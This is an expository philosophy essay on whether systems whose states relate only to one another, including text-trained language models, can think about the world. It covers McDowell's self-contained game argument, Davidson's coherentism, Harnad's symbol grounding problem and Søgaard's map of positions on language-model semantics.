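# Can a system whose states relate only to one another think about the world? McDowell's "self-contained game" objection and the symbol grounding debate

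## What it is for a thought to be about the world

Thoughts and sentences are about things. The belief that Lagos is bigger than Lisbon is about two cities, and whether it is true depends on those cities. Philosophers disagree over what makes this possible, and two arguments concern systems whose states connect only with one another. John McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that if judgements answered only to other judgements, they would be moves in a self-contained game and so would not be about anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) how symbols that lead only to other symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them. Both questions became practical when companies built language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write fluently about cities, diseases and dogs.

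Suppose a woman who speaks no Chinese has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary to learn it from. She looks up the character for "horse", finds a string of other characters, looks those up and finds more. With enough patience she could learn a great deal about which characters go together. Harnad, who invented the case, thought that learning what the characters mean in this way would be hard for someone who already has a language, as codebreakers do, and impossible for someone who has none. A language model trained only on text has far more to learn from, including novels, physics lectures, recipes and quarrels, but all of it is still text. Does the model write about horses, or does it only put the word "horse" where people tend to put it?

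### Content, reference and borrowed meaning

The *representational content* of a thought or sentence is what it represents as being so, and the thought or sentence can be true or false because it has this content. A *judgement* is the act of taking a content to be true. Alex Byrne's *Spin Control* (1996), a commentary on McDowell's book, uses the example of a dog in a manger. Someone looks into the stall and judges that the dog is in the manger, and her judgement is true if the dog is there and false if it isn't. *Reference* is the relation between a word or mental state and the thing or property it is about, here between her thought of the dog and the dog itself. She can refer to the same dog in a judgement with a different content, such as the judgement that it is asleep. A *concept* is an ability used in making such judgements. Byrne stipulates that to have the concept of a square is to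 have a capacity to judge that things are square.

A state has content only if it can misrepresent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the standard example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually triggered by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong. Representing something therefore takes more than being caused by it, which is why a footprint does not represent a foot in this sense. Engineers often use "representation" more loosely, for any pattern of activity in a network that correlates with some feature of the input, so when they report that a model "represents" horses, they may be claiming less than a philosopher would assume.

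A sentence in a book has content only because there are readers. Harnad used books to explain *derived* meaning, which a state has only because someone interprets it or because its user took it from other speakers. A state has *original* meaning in its own right. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) used these terms to apply Harnad's question to language models, asking whether any meaning would remain without interpreters.

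Meaning derived from other speakers is less suspect than meaning derived from interpreters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most people who mention the Andromeda galaxy could not find it in the sky. Their word refers to it because they belong to a community in which the word has a history of use, and nobody concludes that they are talking about nothing. So the fact that a language model's words have derived meaning does not show that they are about nothing. An objector would also have to show that the words get their meaning from interpreters, as a book's do, rather than from other speakers, as an ordinary person's talk of Andromeda does.

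Whether a state refers is also a different question from whether the system understands anything. John Searle's Chinese Room argument (1980) was about understanding. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Harnad's problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière read it, is how the symbols come to mean something, which one can ask while leaving understanding open. In a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that a system can have states with content without having a mind or being conscious. Opinion polls tend to blur the distinction between reference and understanding. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. A respondent could have said no and still have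 held that the model's words refer. One can also ask what a system's states are about without settling whether it is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be the system.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before the network processes a text, a program splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The splits need not follow divisions in meaning. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that its predecessor GPT-3 used one token for 940 but two for 941.

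The model replaces each token with a *vector*, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with very many dimensions. Training shifts these positions so that tokens that appear in similar contexts end up close together, with "age" near "epoch" and both some distance from "coffee". The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s that one could infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, and the vectors apply this idea. The network's layers then adjust each vector using the tokens before it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" takes in information from "class".

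Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$, the probability of token number $i$ given all the tokens before it. Training starts from random parameters, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After "The cat is on the", the untrained model may well rate "seventeen" as highly as "mat". The training procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next in the text and changes the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this billions of times, over text that can run to trillions of words. To write, the trained model produces a likely token, adds it to the end of the passage and starts again.

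The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing a text and bad at following instructions. Training compares each prediction only with the text, never with the things the text describes, so a false sentence in the training data changes the parameters just as a true one does.

Developers then put the base model through *post-training* to make it useful in conversation. They train it on sample questions with good answers. They also ask people to rank several of its answers to the same question for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, train a second network to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Finally, they reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Truth can now affect training in a way it did not before, because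 a rater may mark an answer down for being false. One of the main disputes is whether this changes what the model's internal states are about.

Many current models take in images as well as text, and many use tools such as search engines. A model exposed only to text is now a simplified case, but the worry that symbols lead only to other symbols applies most strongly to it.

### Three senses of isolation

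To say that a system's states relate only to one another can mean three quite different things.

Calling a system self-contained can mean that it is *causally isolated*, so that nothing outside it has ever affected it. Real examples are hard to find. One would be something like a computer that formed by chance in empty space and has shuffled its tokens undisturbed ever since. A language model is not isolated in this way, because people rode horses, bet on them, buried them and wrote about it, and their writing went into the training data. Text, as Coelho Mollo and Millière put it, "bears the world's imprint". If horses had six legs, people would have written different sentences and the model would have ended up with different parameters. The causal route from horses to the model is long and runs through human beings the whole way, which Coelho Mollo and Millière count as a substantial difference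 from the biological case. The woman with the dictionary is also causally connected to horses, since the people who wrote her dictionary knew about them.

A system is *rationally isolated* if the outside world affects it but never gives it a reason for a judgement. Suppose that a drug makes a man believe it is raining. The drug explains his belief but doesn't support it. If all his contact with the world were of this kind, he would be rationally isolated. Stoljar and Zhang (2025) describe language models in a similar way. As Millière and Buckner report their argument, a model can at best reason from premises about words, such as how probable "bananas" is in a given place, and such premises are no evidence about bananas. If the model thinks at all, then, it thinks only about words. Millière and Buckner reply that the argument loses force if the model's internal states already represent things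 outside language. People also constantly get reasons from text. A reader of "bananas contain potassium" has a reason to believe something about bananas, because she takes the sentence as testimony and not as a datum about word order. Stoljar and Zhang's argument works only if a model can never do the same.

*Internal determination* is the thesis that the relations among a system's states entirely fix what those states mean. It is not a condition that a system might be in. In chess, for example, a piece is a bishop because of how it moves and captures among the other pieces, so a bottle top can replace a missing bishop. Someone who accepts the thesis for language thinks that a word's meaning is likewise fixed entirely by its relations to other words.

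The thesis could be true of a creature with excellent eyesight and good reasons for everything it believes, if its senses only prompted it to use its concepts and did nothing to determine what they were concepts of. It can also be false of a system in rational isolation, as Donald Davidson's theory illustrates. Davidson held that only a belief can justify a belief, and also that what beliefs are about depends on the believer's surroundings. Byrne applies this to a brain in a vat, which a computer feeds the signals an ordinary brain would get from its nerves. On Davidson's theory, such a brain has mostly true beliefs, and they are about its electronic environment. McDowell objects that this environment could vary without changing how anything strikes the brain, so the theory gives no real sense to the idea that the brain is in touch with anything in particular. On McDowell's view, therefore,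 Davidson's thinkers are rationally isolated, although the world acts on them and helps to fix what they mean.

The parties to the debate take different positions on causal isolation, rational isolation and internal determination. A text-trained model is not causally isolated, and none of the serious positions depends on claiming that it is. McDowell objects to rational isolation. He grants that the world acts on thinkers but denies that this is enough to make their thoughts about the world. In his lecture *Experiencing the World*, he warns against treating the worry as one about knowledge, as if we could assume that our thoughts have content and had only to check whether they are justified. Davidson accepts that the world's influence on belief is only causal and sees no threat in it. Harnad objects to internal determination and requires a causal connection, through the senses, between symbols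 and the things they name. A robot might meet Harnad's requirement without answering McDowell's objection.

Defenders of language models also disagree about internal determination. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill come closest to accepting it, since they hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, but internal determination requires meaning to lie entirely in such relations. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject it. They think a model's words could refer to things through the history of those words in a community of speakers, as most people's talk of Andromeda does.

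### Søgaard's map of the positions

Anders Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorted the literature by asking whether a model has semantics at all, of what kind, and in virtue of what. By *inferential semantics* he means the relations between one piece of text and another, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. By *referential semantics* he means the relation between words and the world. The possible answers give sixteen combinations by his count, and he found that people had argued for five:

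- Language models have syntax and no semantics. Søgaard puts Searle here, together with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.
- They have inferential semantics only, as Piantadosi and Hill hold.
- They have both kinds, and reference comes from inside, because the structure of a model's internal states matches the structure of what they stand for. Ellie Pavlick and Søgaard himself, in earlier work, are the examples.
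- They have both kinds, and reference comes from outside, through the chain of speakers from whom the model got its words. This is where Mandelkern and Linzen belong.
- Base models have inferential semantics, and only chatbots have referential semantics as well, because people have corrected them. Søgaard attributes this to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that base models and chatbots alike have both kinds of semantics and that reference has both kinds of source. He suggests that internal structure is the more natural source of reference for colour words, and chains of speakers for proper names.

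His evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. It supports what he calls weak referential semantics, a match between a model's states and some other representation of the world, such as the internal states of an image-recognition system. Reference as defined above is a relation to the world itself, which he calls strong referential semantics, and a match between two representations does not establish that relation without further argument. His placing of Coelho Mollo and Millière under "only chatbots" is also out of date. By 2026 they were tentatively arguing that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in restricted domains such as board games.

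Søgaard argues against the chatbots-only position by imagining a base model so good at dialogue that post-training changes none of its parameters. The models before and after post-training are then identical, yet the position implies that only the post-trained one refers. He finds this absurd. Anyone who thinks that history and surroundings help to fix reference will be less troubled, because that view already allows identical systems to have thoughts about different things. For example, Davidson's brain in a vat may be an exact duplicate of the brain of someone looking at a dog.

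McDowell's worry is not on Søgaard's map, because Søgaard does not ask whether the world ever gives a model a reason. Someone could fully accept Søgaard's sixth position, and agree that a model's states refer to horses, without deciding whether a horse could ever be the model's reason for judging anything.

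## McDowell's argument that judgement needs rational constraint from the world

McDowell argues that the world must give thinkers reasons in *Mind and World*, which began as six lectures in Oxford in 1991. He was writing about people, not machines, and he never doubted that people think about the world. He objected that two well-known accounts of how experience bears on belief would make this impossible.

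### The argument in steps

The core of the argument is in the first lecture. McDowell wrote it as continuous prose, but with numbers it runs roughly like this:

1. To judge is to make up one's mind about how things are. A thinker does this freely and is responsible for doing it well, so it always makes sense to ask for her reasons.
2. A judgement has *empirical content*, meaning content about the world we meet in experience, only if it is answerable to how things are. The world must be able to make it correct or incorrect.
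3. A thinker's judgements are answerable to the world only if the world can give her reasons for and against them. It isn't enough for the world to cause them.
4. If nothing except a judgement can be a reason for a judgement, the world never gives her a reason for anything.
5. In that case her judgements have no empirical content. What looked like the use of concepts is a series of moves in a self-contained game, and so it was never the use of concepts at all.
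6. But people plainly do make judgements about the world.
7. So something other than a judgement can be a reason for a judgement.

Almost nobody disputes that people make judgements about the world. Most of the controversy is over step 3, the claim that causes are not enough, which Davidson denied.

McDowell (2000), in *Reason and Nature*, compares judging, which step 1 describes as free, with forming an intention. In both cases a person makes up her mind, and others can criticise how she did it. This freedom doesn't let her choose to believe that it is Tuesday because Tuesday would be convenient. Pietroski (1996), reviewing *Mind and World*, imagines Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson looking at the same scene, where only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim. One could describe the difference between them by listing what each had seen in his life and the state of his nerves. But Holmes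 also has reasons, such as marks on the skin of the kind that snake bites leave, and Watson changes his mind once he sees them. If the scene had simply forced the belief on Holmes, as a tap on the knee forces a kick, Holmes would have had no reason that could change Watson's mind.

Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher from whom McDowell took much of his vocabulary, called the domain in which people justify what they say the *space of reasons*. Judgements belong to it, unlike reflexes such as the knee jerk. But the more we insist on this, the harder it becomes to see how the world constrains judgement. If a thinker answers only to reasons, and all her reasons are further judgements of her own, she could in principle go on making and justifying judgements without any constraint from the world.

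Chess is a self-contained game in this sense. When a player moves her bishop to attack a rook, the move can be legal or illegal, brilliant or stupid. She can defend it with reasons that any expert would accept, but those reasons all concern the rules and the position on the board. Although the piece is called a bishop, nothing that happens to an actual bishop could make her move a mistake. The outside world can still affect the game. For example, a slammed door may startle her into touching the wrong piece. The noise then explains why she made the move, but it has no bearing on whether the move was good.

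The sheet on which she writes down the moves is different. Her entries follow rules of notation, so they too can be well or badly formed. But if she writes that the bishop went to one square when it went to another, the entry is false, however neatly it fits with the other entries, because it answers to what happened on the board. McDowell's claim is that if only judgements could be reasons for judgements, all our judging would be like the moves and none of it like the scoresheet. And then it would not be judging. To judge is to take something to be so, and moving a bishop isn't taking anything to be so. Since concepts are abilities to judge, they would disappear along with the judgements. (Chess players do use concepts, of course, when they think about the game. Those thoughts are like the scoresheet, since the state of the board can show them to be wrong.)

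McDowell traces the point to Immanuel Kant, who wrote, "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind" (translation quoted in Dingli 2002, *On Thinking and the World*). Kant held that knowledge of the world needs two powers working together: *sensibility*, through which things affect us, and *understanding*, through which we think about them. An *intuition* is what sensibility delivers, and by "content" Kant here means that sensory contribution. As Pietroski explains, a thought cut off from it would lack any connection to the thinker's surroundings and so would not be about anything. A person with an empty thought would therefore be thinking nothing, rather than something trivial or false. Kant's second clause means that sensory intake not organised by concepts would not present any feature of the world to anybody.

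### Content before justification

McDowell asks how thinking can be directed at the world at all. In Münster, he called this question *transcendental*, in something like Kant's sense of the word. It comes before the sceptic's question about knowledge. A sceptic who asks how a woman at her kitchen window can know that there is a bird on the fence assumes that her belief is about a bird and a fence. If thinking were only a self-contained game, her belief would not be about anything in the world, so it could be neither true nor false.

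For the same reason, McDowell's requirement can't be that every judgement with content have a good reason behind it. He requires that the world be able to supply reasons that bear on what people think. Someone who guesses the number of coins in a jar has no justification for her number, but her guess has content because counting the coins would tell for or against it. Prejudices can meet the requirement in the same way.

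McDowell thinks that people who feel the transcendental worry usually hold two ideas. The first is that thinking can be right or wrong about the world only if it is answerable to the impressions the world makes on our senses, which the American philosopher W. V. Quine called "the tribunal of experience". The second is that a sensory impression is a natural event, like a bruise or a change of temperature, and that no judgement can be answerable to such an event. Anyone who holds both must conclude that thoughts have no empirical content. Since they obviously do, one of the ideas must be rejected. Davidson rejected the first, while McDowell keeps it and argues that judgements can be answerable to natural events.

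McDowell defends this choice by saying that he explains why the idea he rejects was so tempting, while Davidson dismisses the idea he rejects without addressing those who still find it attractive. This is a fair point about which diagnosis is more satisfying, but it doesn't show that thought needs a tribunal, and a reader who never felt the need for one will get little from it.

In *Human Nature?*, the British philosopher Crispin Wright (1996) called the step from "experience only causes beliefs" to "beliefs have no content" crucial, and complained that McDowell's book does not develop it properly. He supplied an argument on McDowell's behalf. Rational relations between judgements are *internal*, meaning that the judgements would not be the same without them. For example, the judgement that there is a red bird on the fence would be a different judgement if it didn't imply that there is a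 bird on the fence. Causal relations are *external*. The woman could have got the same belief from a bird, a hypnotist or a blow to the head, so its cause alone doesn't settle what it is about. If internal relations fix content, and experience is connected to belief only by causation, then experience contributes nothing to the content of beliefs. Wright found the idea plausible, but warned that it can look dogmatic because it dismisses philosophers' attempts to explain content in natural terms.

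Byrne doubted that content was at issue. The accounts McDowell attacks are theories of what justifies beliefs, and Byrne could not see, except perhaps in one of the two cases, why a bad theory of justification should make it mysterious how beliefs are about things. McDowell has to answer with step 3, because Byrne is right without it. If judgements are answerable to the world only through reasons, then an account on which the world supplies no reasons also leaves judgements without content.

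### The seesaw

Suppose step 3 is true. The woman at the window looks out and judges that there is a red bird on the fence. What gives her a reason to think so?

Many philosophers approach this with a picture that Wright calls the Enclosure Model. Concepts, judgements and reasons occupy an enclosed region. Nature as physics describes it surrounds that region and contains causes and laws, but nothing in it is a reason for anything. In this picture, light bounces off the bird, enters the woman's eye and sets off activity in her nerves. At some point the process crosses into the enclosure and produces a judgement.

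One way to give her a reason is to let something outside thought justify her judgement. If someone asks why she thinks it is a bird, she can mention the beak and the feathers. If he then asks why she thinks there are feathers, she will soon run out of further judgements to offer. It is natural to suppose that she could then point to what she is sensing, a patch of colour and shape that is there before she has any thoughts about it. Philosophers call this the *Given*. She did not make the patch up and can't change it by thinking, so it seems to provide the outside constraint that the game of chess lacked. Dingli takes the American philosopher C. I. Lewis as its main proponent. In a 1929 book, Lewis described the Given as something that thought neither creates nor alters, and added that describing it, or even naming it, already interprets it.

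A reason to believe that there is a red bird on the fence has to favour that belief over others, such as the belief that there is a green bird or a red glove. The judgement "That patch is red" would help, but it uses the concept of red. If we take the concept away, as Lewis says we must to reach the Given itself, only an event in the woman's senses remains, and that event doesn't favour any belief over another. Sellars called the idea that such an event could justify a judgement the *Myth of the Given*.

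In Münster, McDowell compared an impression, so understood, to a dent in a wax tablet. A theorist might be able to work out from the dent's shape what made it, much as a mechanic works out from a dent in a car door that the car hit a post. But the mechanic's reason is the fact that the door has a dent of a certain shape, which he has noticed and could report, rather than the dent itself. McDowell adds that replacing the wax with sophisticated physiology would make no difference.

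The Given does provide an excuse. If the light from the fence made the woman believe there was a red bird, and she couldn't help it, nobody should blame her. But McDowell writes that the Given "offers exculpations where we wanted justifications" (quoted in Thornton (2007), *An Aesthetic Grounding for the Role of Concepts in Experience*). A juror who votes guilty because someone hypnotised her has an excuse for her vote, but she has no reason to think that the defendant did it.

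One can retreat instead to Davidson's view that only a belief can justify a belief. Philosophers call this *coherentism*, because it makes justification depend on how beliefs fit together. The bird causes the woman to believe that there is a red bird on the fence, and whether that belief is justified depends on how it fits with her other beliefs, such as that the light is good, that she is wearing her glasses, and that red birds often come to her feeder in winter. If she also believed that a neighbour had been putting plastic birds on fences, she might give it up. This view avoids treating a dent as a reason. But neither the bird nor her seeing it is now a reason for anything, because all her reasons are beliefs, just as all the chess player's reasons are facts about the game.

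McDowell's image for this is "a frictionless spinning in a void", which Byrne thinks is the best metaphor in the book. It is slightly misleading, because a coherentist's thinker can't believe whatever she likes. As Wright points out, the world keeps causing her to form beliefs, and her other beliefs limit what she can do with them. McDowell's objection is that neither constraint is both rational and external. On the coherentist account, the world's influence is merely causal, and only her other beliefs constrain her rationally.

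Once one recognises this, the Given looks attractive again, since it was at least supposed to provide a reason from outside the woman's own beliefs. Then one remembers why it failed. McDowell calls this back-and-forth a seesaw, and thinks much modern philosophy has been stuck on it.

### Experience that already has content

McDowell rejects an assumption behind both ends of the seesaw, that the senses by themselves deliver something without concepts. On his account, the woman sees that there is a red bird on the fence, rather than receiving a patch of colour and then forming a judgement about it. If she takes her experience at face value, she judges the same thing that she sees. The experience and the judgement have the same conceptual content, so it is no harder to see how the experience could be a reason for her judgement than to see how another judgement could.

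An experience is not a judgement, because a person has no control over the content of her experience but decides whether to endorse it. Pietroski mentions McDowell's example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and judges that they are equal. Similarly, a woman who knows about the plastic birds can decline to judge that there is a bird on her fence, even though it still looks to her exactly as if there is one.

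McDowell says that judging *exercises* conceptual capacities, while perceiving only *actualises* them. The capacities are the same, but in perception the world triggers them. Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter, in a paper from the Münster colloquium, compares this to a film hero trained in the martial arts, who normally decides when to fight but is so thoroughly trained that the mere presence of a villain makes him strike. The comparison shows how a capacity for free action can operate involuntarily. It can't show how the result could be a reason, since a reflex punch doesn't support any conclusion. McDowell relies entirely on the claim that experience has content to explain how perception can provide reasons.

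Giving experiences content is not enough for McDowell to avoid both coherentism and the Myth of the Given. Wright notes that a reader might well wonder how McDowell differs from the coherentist if he has only added experiences to the set of things that must cohere. The bird could cause the woman's experience without rationally constraining it, just as it causes her belief on Davidson's account. Her thinking would then include experiences as well as beliefs, but it would still be a self-contained game.

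McDowell's argument requires that in a good case the experience takes in the fact itself, and he says so outright in the Münster lecture. The woman sees that there is a red bird on the fence, and what she sees is itself a fact about the garden. Robert Brandom, another philosopher influenced by Sellars, had asked why McDowell wanted experiences as well as facts, if facts make judgements correct and stimulated nerves cause them. McDowell replied that a fact can't be the woman's reason unless it is available to her, and that having the experience is having the fact available. He blamed the puzzlement on a habit of thinking that mental life goes on in a part of the person, so that an experience must be an item in her head from which she has to reach conclusions about the bird.

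This commits McDowell to the view that the world consists of the kind of thing people can think, since he holds that facts can be the contents of experience. Dingli quotes his statement that there is "no ontological gap" between what one can think and what can be the case. Some critics have accused him of idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds. He replies that "thought" can mean either an act of thinking or what someone thinks. The bird would have been on the fence even if nobody had ever looked, so the fact is independent of all acts of thinking and can constrain them from outside. It can still be thought, since "there is a red bird on the fence" states it exactly. The argument requires only that reasons come from outside the thinker's own thinking, not from outside everything that can be thought.

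The British philosopher Gareth Evans (d. 1980) offered a less demanding way off the seesaw. He held that experience represents the thinker's surroundings, and so can be accurate or inaccurate, without drawing on the concepts she uses in judgement. He took it to be the product of an information system more primitive than judgement. On this view the woman's experience could represent something red on the fence even if she had no concept of red. McDowell's objection, as Thornton explains it, is that the word "content" only makes it seem that such an experience could be a reason. A relation counts as rational only if the thinker can examine it for herself, and she can't do that if her concepts don't extend to one of the things it relates.

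Byrne has a good answer to this. Suppose we agree that people must be able to state their reasons, at least in a minimal way. Asked why she thinks the bird is red, the woman says that it looks red. She needs the concept of red to say this, and she needed it anyway to judge that the bird is red, but it doesn't follow that she needed it to have the experience. Describing a noise in words does not make the noise verbal. Evans's account seems to avoid the self-contained game as well as McDowell's does. Unlike a dent, an experience that represents something red on the fence can be right or wrong about the fence, and it favours one judgement over another. If step 3 is true, the argument shows that experience must be able to supply reasons. It takes a further argument to show that only conceptual experience can supply them.

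### Second nature

McDowell still has to explain how an impression, which happens to a living body when light strikes it, could involve concepts. He agrees with Sellars that explaining an event by a law of nature is quite different from making sense of it by reasons. If nature is only what falls under such laws, experience that involves concepts isn't natural and begins to seem magical.

Wright describes the two responses McDowell wants to avoid, both of which accept that nature is the realm of law. *Bald naturalism* tries to recast talk of reasons and meanings in scientific terms. *Rampant platonism* puts reasons in a realm of their own outside nature, to which human beings somehow have access. McDowell rejects the shared premise. He accepts that the sciences can legitimately explain things by laws, but denies that only what they explain in this way is natural.

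McDowell takes from Aristotle the idea of a *second nature*, the habits of thought and action that people acquire through upbringing, a process he calls *Bildung*. Children are born as animals, and in learning a language they learn to ask for reasons, to give them and to be moved by them. Reading shows how such training can change perception. An adult who can read English and glances at a stop sign can't help seeing the word, rather than just four white shapes on a red background. Nobody is born with this ability, but it isn't supernatural. A physiologist could trace everything that happens in her eyes and brain, and it would still be true that she saw that the sign said "stop" and that this was her reason for braking. On McDowell's view, all adult human perception is like this.

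The cat on the windowsill is a problem for McDowell because it watches the same bird but has never learned a language. He doesn't deny that cats perceive things. He says, as Dingli reports, that animals without language live in an "environment" and not in a "world". The cat responds to the bird, but the bird doesn't give the cat a reason for judging anything, because the cat doesn't judge. This position is consistent, but it makes the cat's perception different in kind from the woman's. Evans could say instead that they share an information system and that the woman can also make judgements based on what it delivers. Even Pietroski, who has some sympathy with the idea that humans are rational animals with a distinctive second nature, thought McDowell's emphasis on learning a language unhelpful.

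Second nature also explains less than one might hope, since McDowell does not say at what age or by what mechanism a child's senses come to draw on her concepts. He would not have regarded this as a gap. Dingli describes McDowell's method as a form of *quietism*, which tries to remove the assumptions that make something look impossible and offers no theory in their place. If the only obstacle to conceptual experience was the belief that nature contains only what falls under laws, then removing that belief is enough. But second nature does not answer other doubts about conceptual experience, such as Byrne's.

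### What McDowell took back in 2008

In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell rejected two of his earlier assumptions about the content of experience. The first was that this content is *propositional*, the kind of content that a whole sentence expresses, such as that there is a red bird on the fence. The second was that it includes everything the experience enables a person to know without inference.

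His own example was a cardinal. Suppose the woman at the window knows her birds and recognises the cardinal at once, without comparing it with a photograph in a field guide. On the old view, "cardinal" therefore had to be part of the content of her experience. But a visitor beside her who has never heard of cardinals might have the bird in view in just the same way. It is more natural to say that the experience makes the bird visually present to both of them, and that the woman can also recognise it.

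McDowell suggests limiting the content of visual experience to the qualities that sight alone detects, such as colour, and those it shares with other senses, such as shape and movement. He adds that the general form of the experience may present the thing as an animal, because animals occupy space in distinctive ways, such as perching or hopping. The experience presents the bird with its colour and posture all together, rather than as a proposition. McDowell calls this *intuitional* content, after Kant's word for what the senses deliver. To judge that the bird is red, the woman has to pick out one aspect of what is in view and put it into a form that a sentence could express. McDowell still calls the content conceptual because it is already in a form that lets her do this.

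*Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) defends McDowell's earlier view against both changes. In a 2008 blog post about McDowell's revision, Thornton wrote that the old account made it easy to see how the world could rationally constrain judgement, because the experience and the judgement had the same content. On the new account the two are supposed to share some content, but Thornton was no longer sure what it was, or how an experience without propositional content makes a judgement reasonable.

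The self-contained game argument still works after the revision, because it requires only that something other than a judgement can be a reason. But McDowell can no longer give his best explanation of how experience could be a reason, which was that it has the same content as the judgement it supports. He has also moved closer to Evans. Both now hold that experience presents the bird in a form unlike that of a judgement, and both need to explain how the woman gets from the experience to the judgement. They still disagree about whether she could see the bird in this way without the concepts she uses to talk about it.

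## The reply that causal constraint is enough

McDowell needs experience to supply reasons only because he thinks causes alone cannot make a judgement answerable to the world. Donald Davidson thought causes were enough, provided thinkers also interpret one another. On his account, the world causes beliefs in us, but only beliefs can justify beliefs, and most of what anyone believes is still true of the things that typically cause it. If he was right, thinking was never at risk of becoming a self-contained game, so there is no need to explain how an experience, such as a glimpse of a bird, could be a reason for a belief.

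### How interpretation ties beliefs to their causes

Suppose a linguist arrives in a village whose language no outsider speaks. Whenever a heron lands on the river, a fisherman says "kiru". She wants to know what he means and what he believes, and she can't find out either without the other. If "kiru" means that a heron has landed, he believes that a heron has landed. But if he thinks that his dead grandfather visits the river as a bird, perhaps "kiru" means that his grandfather is back. She can observe only which sentences he accepts and what is happening around him when he does.

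*Experience and Rational External Constraint* (Liang 2002) describes how Davidson thought the interpreter must proceed. She starts with whatever causes the fisherman to accept his simplest sentences, and interprets him so that as many of them as possible are true, which Davidson called the *principle of charity*. Herons cause the fisherman to say "kiru", so she takes the sentence to be about herons, but she reconsiders if grandfather keeps coming up in the rest of what he says. She relies on charity because she has no other way to begin understanding him, not out of kindness. If every attempt to find him mostly right failed, she would have to doubt whether he had beliefs at all.

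The argument so far allows that the fisherman might be wrong about everything even though a charitable linguist takes him to be right. Davidson rules this out with a claim about what it is to have beliefs. In Pietroski's simplified version, someone has thoughts if all the evidence about what he is disposed to say and do would support a charitable interpretation of him. So nobody could have beliefs that are mostly false of whatever regularly causes them, because nothing would make them false beliefs about herons rather than true beliefs about something else.

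Single mistakes are still possible. One foggy morning the fisherman says "kiru" at a white plastic bag. Herons regularly make him say it and bags do not, so the sentence keeps its meaning and he is wrong.

A belief can now be justified by other beliefs alone. If a belief fits well with most of what the fisherman believes, and most of what he believes is true, he may presume that it is true too. Davidson called this a coherence theory of truth and knowledge, but Brons (2016) argues in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification* that it is better understood as a theory of justification. The fisherman's belief that there is a heron is reasonable if it fits with his other beliefs, but it is true only if there is a heron.

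### The brain in the vat

On Davidson's theory, charity is the reason the brain in a vat has mostly true beliefs. An interpreter who can see the whole laboratory looks for whatever regularly puts the brain into the state that the fisherman is in when he thinks "kiru". She finds that the cause is a certain condition of the computer, not herons. The brain therefore has no beliefs about herons, so it isn't deceived about them.

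Bueno, in *Davidson and Skepticism*, denies that this sort of argument answers the sceptic. McDowell instead objects, on page 17 of *Mind and World*, that the argument "starts too late". Charity tells an interpreter how to match a body of beliefs to the world, but McDowell wants to know how a creature on which the world acts only as a cause could have beliefs at all. The vat case does not reassure him either, because someone who learns that her beliefs must be true, whatever they turn out to be about, becomes less sure of what she believes and does not regain contact with the world. The objects of her beliefs are "merely noumenal" for her, to use Kant's term for what lies beyond all possible experience.

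Pietroski thought Davidson could turn the complaint round and say that McDowell's objection comes too late. Davidson explained what having beliefs consists in, rather than taking beliefs for granted and then asking whether they were true. On his account, believers are in touch with the world from the start, since truth is a relation between what represents and what it represents. Perhaps rational constraint from outside is just standing in such relations to one's surroundings. To reject this, McDowell would have to find a fault in Davidson's account of interpretation, and Pietroski could not see that he had.

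McDowell comes closest to an argument when he remarks that the brain's surroundings could vary without changing how anything strikes it. Pietroski replies that "strike" is ambiguous. Different things strike the brain in different surroundings, even if everything seems the same to it, and McDowell still has to show why this sameness would prevent the brain from thinking about those things. If a woman secretly replaces her husband's mug with an exact duplicate, nothing seems different to him at breakfast, but he is now thinking about a different mug from the one he thought about yesterday. Few people would conclude that he can't think about mugs. *Externalism*, the view that what a thought refers to depends partly on the thinker's history and surroundings, allows for many such cases, and McDowell is himself an externalist.

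McDowell does have an answer. In the Münster lecture he says that involvement with facts is essential to a mental state, and not just a convenient way of describing it from outside. He can therefore say that the husband is in a different state of mind when he sees the old mug than when he sees the new one, even though he can't tell the difference. In Davidson's picture, the mug appears only in the interpreter's description. But anyone who accepts McDowell's answer has already accepted his theory of experience, so it gives a follower of Davidson no independent reason to adopt McDowell's view.

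### Davidson's reply

Davidson replied in 1999 that McDowell had misunderstood him, since he had never treated causes and reasons as separate realms. He had argued from his earliest papers that the reasons for which people act also cause their actions, and he held that all reasoning depends on some beliefs causing others. Liang accepts this but doubts that it ends the quarrel. A belief can be both a cause and a reason because it has content, and Davidson held that experience has no content. On Davidson's account, when the fisherman sees a heron, the experience causes his belief and other beliefs justify it, whereas McDowell wants the experience to do both.

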